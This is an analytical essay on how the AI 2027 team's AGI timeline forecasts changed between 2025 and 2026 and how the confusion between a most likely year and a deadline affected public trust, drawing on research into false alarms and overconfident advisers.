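Marcus's bet with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy adviser, will be a clearer test. Marcus bet that AI would not be able to do eight of ten difficult tasks by the end of 2027. The tasks include writing a book good enough for a Pulitzer Prize and making a scientific discovery worthy of a Nobel.

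## What a changed date does to trust

The deadline for Marcus's bet with Brundage is the end of 2027. The 2027 in the title of *AI 2027* was only the year Kokotajlo thought most likely for the intelligence explosion, but many people read it as a deadline too. When he and his colleagues gave later dates, some of those people felt the team had misled them.

### How a most likely year became a deadline

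Kokotajlo's median for AGI was also 2027 until February 2025, two months before publication. He then moved it to 2028, mainly because he found Lifland and Jurkovic's benchmarks-and-gaps method convincing, according to AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*.

The team held a survey to choose a title. Kokotajlo's first choice was "What 2027 Looks Like", after his 2021 post, and his third was "What Superintelligence Looks Like". He later thought only the third would have been an improvement. Yudkowsky complained that the title gave up credibility in 2027 for attention in 2025. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, found the dates too aggressive but told Kokotajlo not to worry about the title. Barak argued that if AI no longer looks like a normal technology by the end of 2027, nobody will hold the title against the team, and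 if AI still does, "AI 2029" would not have helped. He may be right about how people will judge the scenario in 2028, but the title was already hurting the team's credibility in 2025.

AI 2027 carried caveats about its date from the start. A footnote on the front page said that the team's medians were somewhat later than 2027, and Alexander subtitled his launch post "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". Even the team has been casual about the distinction between the most likely year and the median. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland said that they had tried to write what was most likely, and that people could debate whether this meant "the median or the mode or whatever".

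The difference can be large. Suppose that on 3 April 2025 a forecaster has a median wait of five years for an intelligence explosion. (This is an invented example, and nobody on the team published this curve.) Her waiting time is lognormal, meaning that its logarithm follows a bell curve, so the wait can be very long but never negative. The spread of the bell curve, σ, is 0.9. The chance that the explosion comes within *t* years is then

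Φ((ln *t* − ln 5)/0.9),

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value.

| Year | Chance in that year | Chance by the end of it |
|---|---|---|
| 2025, from 3 April | 2% | 2% |
| 2026 | 10% | 12% |
| 2027 | 13% | 25% |
| 2028 | 12% | 37% |
| 2029 | 10% | 48% |
| 2030 | 8% | 56% |

The curve peaks 5 × e^(−0.81) years after publication, or about 2.2 years, which is June 2027. So 2027 is her most likely year, but she gives it only a 13% chance, and a 75% chance that the explosion comes later or never. She could truthfully tell one journalist that 2027 is the most likely year and another that the explosion probably won't happen by the end of 2027.

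A small change in her forecast could also shift her most likely year, which is only about one percentage point more probable than 2028. If she became slightly surer of her five-year median and lowered σ to 0.7, her most likely year would move to 2028, and a headline writer could report a delay.

Real forecasts can peak years before their median. *Thoughts on AI 2027*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky works, noted that the AGI forecasts on the public forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold both peaked around the end of 2027 but had medians in 2031.

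Someone who mistakes a forecaster's most likely year for a deadline will lose far too much trust in the forecaster if that year passes without an explosion. Suppose a reader thinks it equally likely that the forecaster above is right and that AI is much slower, with only a 1% chance of an explosion by the end of 2027. If she knows that the forecaster gave a 25% chance, reaching the end of 2027 without an explosion should lower her confidence in the forecaster from 50% to 0.75/(0.75 + 0.99), or 43%. If she wrongly believes that the forecaster gave a 90% chance, her confidence should fall to 0.10/(0.10 + 0.99), or 9%.

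### The dates, and what they were dates for

The team has changed the milestone as well as the date. The automated coder milestone is the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The superhuman AI researcher milestone comes later, when the company would prefer automated researchers alone to the world's best human researchers working without AI. The team now defines AGI as an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

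| When | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025, *AI 2027* published | AGI | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025, clarifying note added on the 22nd | AGI | 2030 | 2035 |
| December 2025 model, with forecasts from January 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| The same | AGI | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated coder, if companies go as fast as technically feasible | November 2027 | January 2030 |
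| 10 November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher, if there is no substantial deliberate slowdown | Likely in 2027 | Likely in 2027 |

All the dates above the last row are medians. The note of 22 November 2025 gave no new ones.

The last two rows are easy to misread because Kokotajlo's date barely changes while the milestone becomes harder. In August he gave a 50% chance that a superhuman AI researcher would arrive before 2029, and Lifland's median for the same milestone was about 2030. Lifland's forecast moved by about three years in three months, mostly because of METR's report on Anthropic.

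The April change had several causes. In their *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) cited new METR data, and Kokotajlo cut his estimate of how long time horizons take to double from 5.5 months to 4. He also lowered the 80% time horizon he thought an automated coder needed from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At one doubling every four months, that decision alone brings the date forward by about six months. It may have been a good decision, but it was a judgement about a model, which nobody can check the way they can check a METR measurement.

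The ranges around these dates were very wide. In the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, published in August, Lifland gave a 10% chance of an automated coder by June 2027 and a 90% chance by October 2070. That 43-year range describes his view much better than the single date of January 2030.

### "Officially postponed"

In November 2025 Kokotajlo wrote on X that things seemed to be going somewhat slower than in *AI 2027*, and gave his timeline as "around 2030, lots of uncertainty though". In *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, Marcus took this as proof that America had built its AI policy and much of its economy around a fantasy. He added that Sriram Krishnan, a senior policy adviser at the White House, was "frankly pissed that he was sold a bill of goods".

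That was Marcus's description of Krishnan's mood, and Marcus had been attacking the scenario for months. If Krishnan took 2027 as the team's firm prediction, he could fairly complain about the title, but his case against the forecast was weak because the footnote and several interviews had given later dates. His complaint still matters because the team wanted to reach busy officials, and a White House adviser who feels misled could ignore the next warning, however careful it is.

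Marcus then made a firmer prediction than the team had, writing that AGI is "NOT in fact coming in Trump's second term", which ends in January 2029. Kokotajlo's new median did not justify that certainty. In the invented example above, where the median is April 2030, there is a 38% chance of an explosion before Trump leaves office.

The press covered the story in January 2026, after the AI Futures Project published its new model. *The Guardian*'s headline was "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". *The Independent*'s *AI 'could be last technology humanity ever builds'* reported that a "doom timeline" had slipped, but noted that the new model gave no date for AI dominating humanity. TechCentral.ie's *AI expert pushes back deadline for arrival of superintelligent AI* (2026) used the word "deadline" and gave the new date as 2030, whereas *The Independent*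 gave 2034.

The 2034 figure came from the model's output with Lifland's median estimates, which the project's website displayed by default. The AI Futures Project complained that *The Guardian*, *The Independent* and others had compared this figure with the old most likely year, 2027, and had presented it as Kokotajlo's view. Kokotajlo's median for AGI had moved by about two and a half years and Lifland's by about three and a half, rather than the seven years that a change from 2027 to 2034 suggests.

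The team was right about the comparison, but it had made the mistake easy to make. It admitted that it had not reported its old medians or its new mode very prominently, and it did not add Kokotajlo's estimates to the website until after the articles came out. The Independent had correctly described 2027 as the most likely year, so a journalist could understand the original claim and still make a bad comparison.

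### "After all"

On 10 November 2026 Lifland and colleagues published a new forecast under the headline "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". The headline left out that the forecast assumed no substantial deliberate slowdown and gave a 35–65% chance of AGI before 2028. "After all" also suggested that the team had originally predicted 2027 and was now returning to that date. The press had read the title "AI 2027" as that original prediction, and the team had spent January denying it.

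Nine days later the military news site Defense One published *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026), whose headline reported that superintelligent AI "may arrive as soon as next year". The word "may" makes this more cautious than the team's own headline, but the Defense One headline also omits the condition. Even careful critics shorten the claim. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, correctly reported the range of 35–65% but then summed it up as a prediction of superintelligence in 2027, although at the lower end of that range it is more likely *not* to arrive by then.

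Tadepalli first wrote an explainer that largely endorsed METR's findings, but grew less comfortable with that position as he thought about it. His main objection is that METR studied the automation of AI research, while the forecast goes on to predict an AI that beats experts at nearly everything. People who expect AGI to take decades often accept that AI research could speed up, but they doubt that a superhuman AI researcher could quickly master other fields, where it may have to collect data slowly from the outside world. METR's report has no evidence on that step, so it gives them little reason to bring their AGI dates forward.

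Mowshowitz had nearly the opposite complaint, that people should have changed their forecasts months earlier. He advised people to distrust any plan that needs more time than 2027 allows, and any plan that fails if nothing happens in 2027. He cared much less about who had been wrong before. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, rejected the team's charts altogether but called the forecasters honest, competent and in many cases "stunningly accurate". He separated trust in the forecast from trust in the forecasters, which people reacting in November 2025 had mostly failed to do.

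### Moving in both directions

The April 2026 update had the subtitle "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!" This defence is sound but limited. A forecaster who gives the same date whatever happens is ignoring the evidence, and one whose dates only move later is probably biased. The team's forecasts have moved in both directions over a longer period. Lifland's median for transformative AI was 2060 in 2021. His median for AGI was 2031 by April 2025 and 2035 that November, before moving earlier again.

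A forecaster's median date can move without new evidence about AI. If the forecaster in the invented example sees a year pass without an explosion, and learns nothing else, her median becomes about two and a half months later because she has ruled out the earliest dates. Between January 2025 and January 2026, Kokotajlo's median moved by nearly three and a half years, more than the passing of a year would explain, so he had changed his mind.

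A forecaster who moves dates both earlier and later may still be changing them by the wrong amount. A good forecaster's next change should be hard to predict, because if she expects to lower a probability next month, she should lower it today. Someone who overreacts to news often has to reverse the last change, while someone who reacts too slowly makes several changes in a row in the same direction. Kokotajlo's dates moved later four times in a row, in February, August and November 2025 and January 2026, and then earlier three times in a row, so they reversed direction once in six opportunities. If each direction were a coin toss, the chance of one reversal or none would be about 11%. This pattern fits Mowshowitz's complaint about slow updating better than Tadepalli's about haste, but seven changes are too few to settle it, and Tadepalli was criticising only the last and largest of them.

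None of this helps someone who sees only headlines. She read in April 2025 that the date was 2027, in January 2026 that it was 2030 or 2034, and in November 2026 that it was 2027 again. She can't tell whether the forecasters are following the evidence or guessing. The team could make the difference easier to see by always reporting the chance of the same event by the same date. "We now give 30% to AGI before 2030, down from 45%" is less exciting than a new date for catastrophe, but it doesn't set a deadline that can be missed.

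### Crying wolf

In late November 2026, nobody could yet call *AI 2027* a false alarm, because 2027 had not begun. Some readers already worried that it would turn out to be one, and that people would then ignore a later warning that was true.

The best evidence for this fear comes from tornadoes. About three-quarters of American tornado warnings are false alarms, but the share varies by place. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter (2009) found that tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 killed and injured more people where false alarms had been more common. An increase of one standard deviation in the share of false alarms was associated with 12–29% more expected deaths, after allowing for other differences between the tornadoes and the places they hit. Joseph Trainor and colleagues (2015) found that people in counties with more false alarms were less likely to protect themselves, which is a likely reason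 for the extra casualties. But people's impressions of how often their local warnings were wrong had little to do with the real rate.

Hurricane evacuations provide some contrary evidence. In 1996 residents of the South Carolina coast were told to leave for two hurricanes in two months, but both hit North Carolina instead. Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter interviewed residents afterwards and found that most did not let the unnecessary evacuations decide what they would do next time.

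False alarms about AI could do less harm than false tornado warnings, or more. The harm could be smaller because a county gets many tornado warnings, each over within about an hour, so people form habits in response to them. Nobody has seen dozens of AI takeover warnings expire, and moving a forecast from 2028 to 2030 is not much like a warning that ends without a tornado. The harm could be greater because people in Oklahoma know that tornadoes are real, so a false alarm can only make them doubt the forecasters' skill. Someone whose first warning about AI takeover comes to nothing could also conclude that there was never any danger, and no earlier disaster would correct her.

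The public may also blame one forecaster for another's false alarms. In March 2024 Elon Musk wrote that AI would probably be smarter than any single human the following year. By the end of 2025, few people thought this had happened. Someone who vaguely remembers that "they" said 2025 could hold it against Kokotajlo, who never gave that date. People in Trainor's study similarly misjudged their own county's record.

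Good warnings will often be false alarms. Suppose a town can salt its roads for £1,000 and would otherwise lose £10,000 if they freeze. It should salt them whenever the chance of ice is above 10%, so on nights when the chance is just above 10%, about nine warnings in ten will be false alarms. Similarly, if losing control of AI would be far worse than preparing for it unnecessarily, a forecaster should warn people even when the chance is 10%, although it probably won't happen and the forecaster will then look foolish.

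In 2015 Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn tested a decision like this. Participants decided night after night whether to salt a town's roads, using a temperature forecast and advice from a computer that sometimes recommended salt when no ice came. Very high rates of false alarms led to worse decisions, but so did very low ones, since a system that rarely gives a false alarm will miss some freezes. Reducing the rate slightly made no significant difference to how often participants followed the advice, but telling them the probability of freezing improved both their compliance and their decisions.

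This suggests that calling the scenario "AI 2028" would have gained the *AI 2027* team little trust, which is close to Barak's point about 2029, and that printing the odds beside the title would have gained them more. But the benefit of giving probabilities could be smaller for AI, because participants in the road experiment could learn what a 30% chance of ice meant by seeing many nights, and nobody can learn what a 30% chance of an AI takeover means that way.

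### Confident sources that turn out wrong

A forecaster who turns out to be wrong loses more trust if he had sounded sure. Elizabeth Tenney and colleagues (2007) asked people to judge witnesses in an imaginary trial, some of whom turned out to be wrong about a detail. The error hurt a witness's credibility more if he had been confident about that detail than if he had said he wasn't certain. After the error, the less confident witness could even seem more credible. People seemed to be judging whether the witness knew the limits of his own knowledge.

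On this evidence, the effect of the later dates on trust in Kokotajlo should depend on which of his statements people had seen. Those who had read the footnote knew he was unsure of 2027 and should have lost little trust in him, while to those who knew only the title, he seemed to have been confident and wrong. The August 2026 update was riskier for trust. The authors wrote that they felt "somewhat more confident", partly because three methods gave similar dates, and less than three months later they announced that events had surprised all of them.

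How a person expresses confidence also matters. Tenney and colleagues (2019) compared advisers who were overconfident in words with advisers who only looked and sounded sure of themselves. Both made a better first impression than cautious advisers. Once people saw how badly the advisers had performed, they thought worse of those who had put their confidence into words than of the cautious ones. They still preferred the advisers who had shown confidence only in their manner, and who had never claimed anything that proved false, to the cautious ones.

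A written scenario has no tone of voice, but in *AI 2027* the present tense, the exact months and the 6–4 vote convey confidence in a similar way, while the doubts are stated explicitly. If the comparison holds, the storytelling could remain persuasive after the dates have proved wrong, and readers would mostly blame the title, which is the team's boldest explicit claim. Nobody has tested this with a scenario.

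In all these experiments people soon learned the right answer. Sunita Sah, Don Moore and Robert MacCoun (2013) studied what happens when they don't. Confident advisers who proved inaccurate lost credibility when people could see their record. When the record was missing or cost money to see, confident advisers had more influence whether or not they were accurate, and people were less interested in buying a confident adviser's record. Forecasts of superintelligence are closer to this second case. A sceptic who says flatly that AGI is decades away benefits from the lack of a record as much as someone who says it is coming next year, and for longer, because it will be decades before anyone can prove him wrong.

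Readers can check the November 2026 forecast unusually soon. A 2027 with no slowdown and no superhuman AI researcher would now damage the team's credibility more than before, because the team now thinks such a researcher is more likely than not to arrive that year. If the reader in the earlier example takes "likely" to mean 60%, such a year should lower her confidence in the forecast from 50% to 0.40/(0.40 + 0.99), or 29%.

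The condition could still cause an argument. Suppose one company pauses a training run for two months, its rivals carry on, and no superhuman researcher has appeared by January 2028. The team could say the pause caused the delay, and Marcus could say the forecast was wrong. They could avoid most of this by agreeing in advance how many companies would have to pause, and for how long, for the pause to count.
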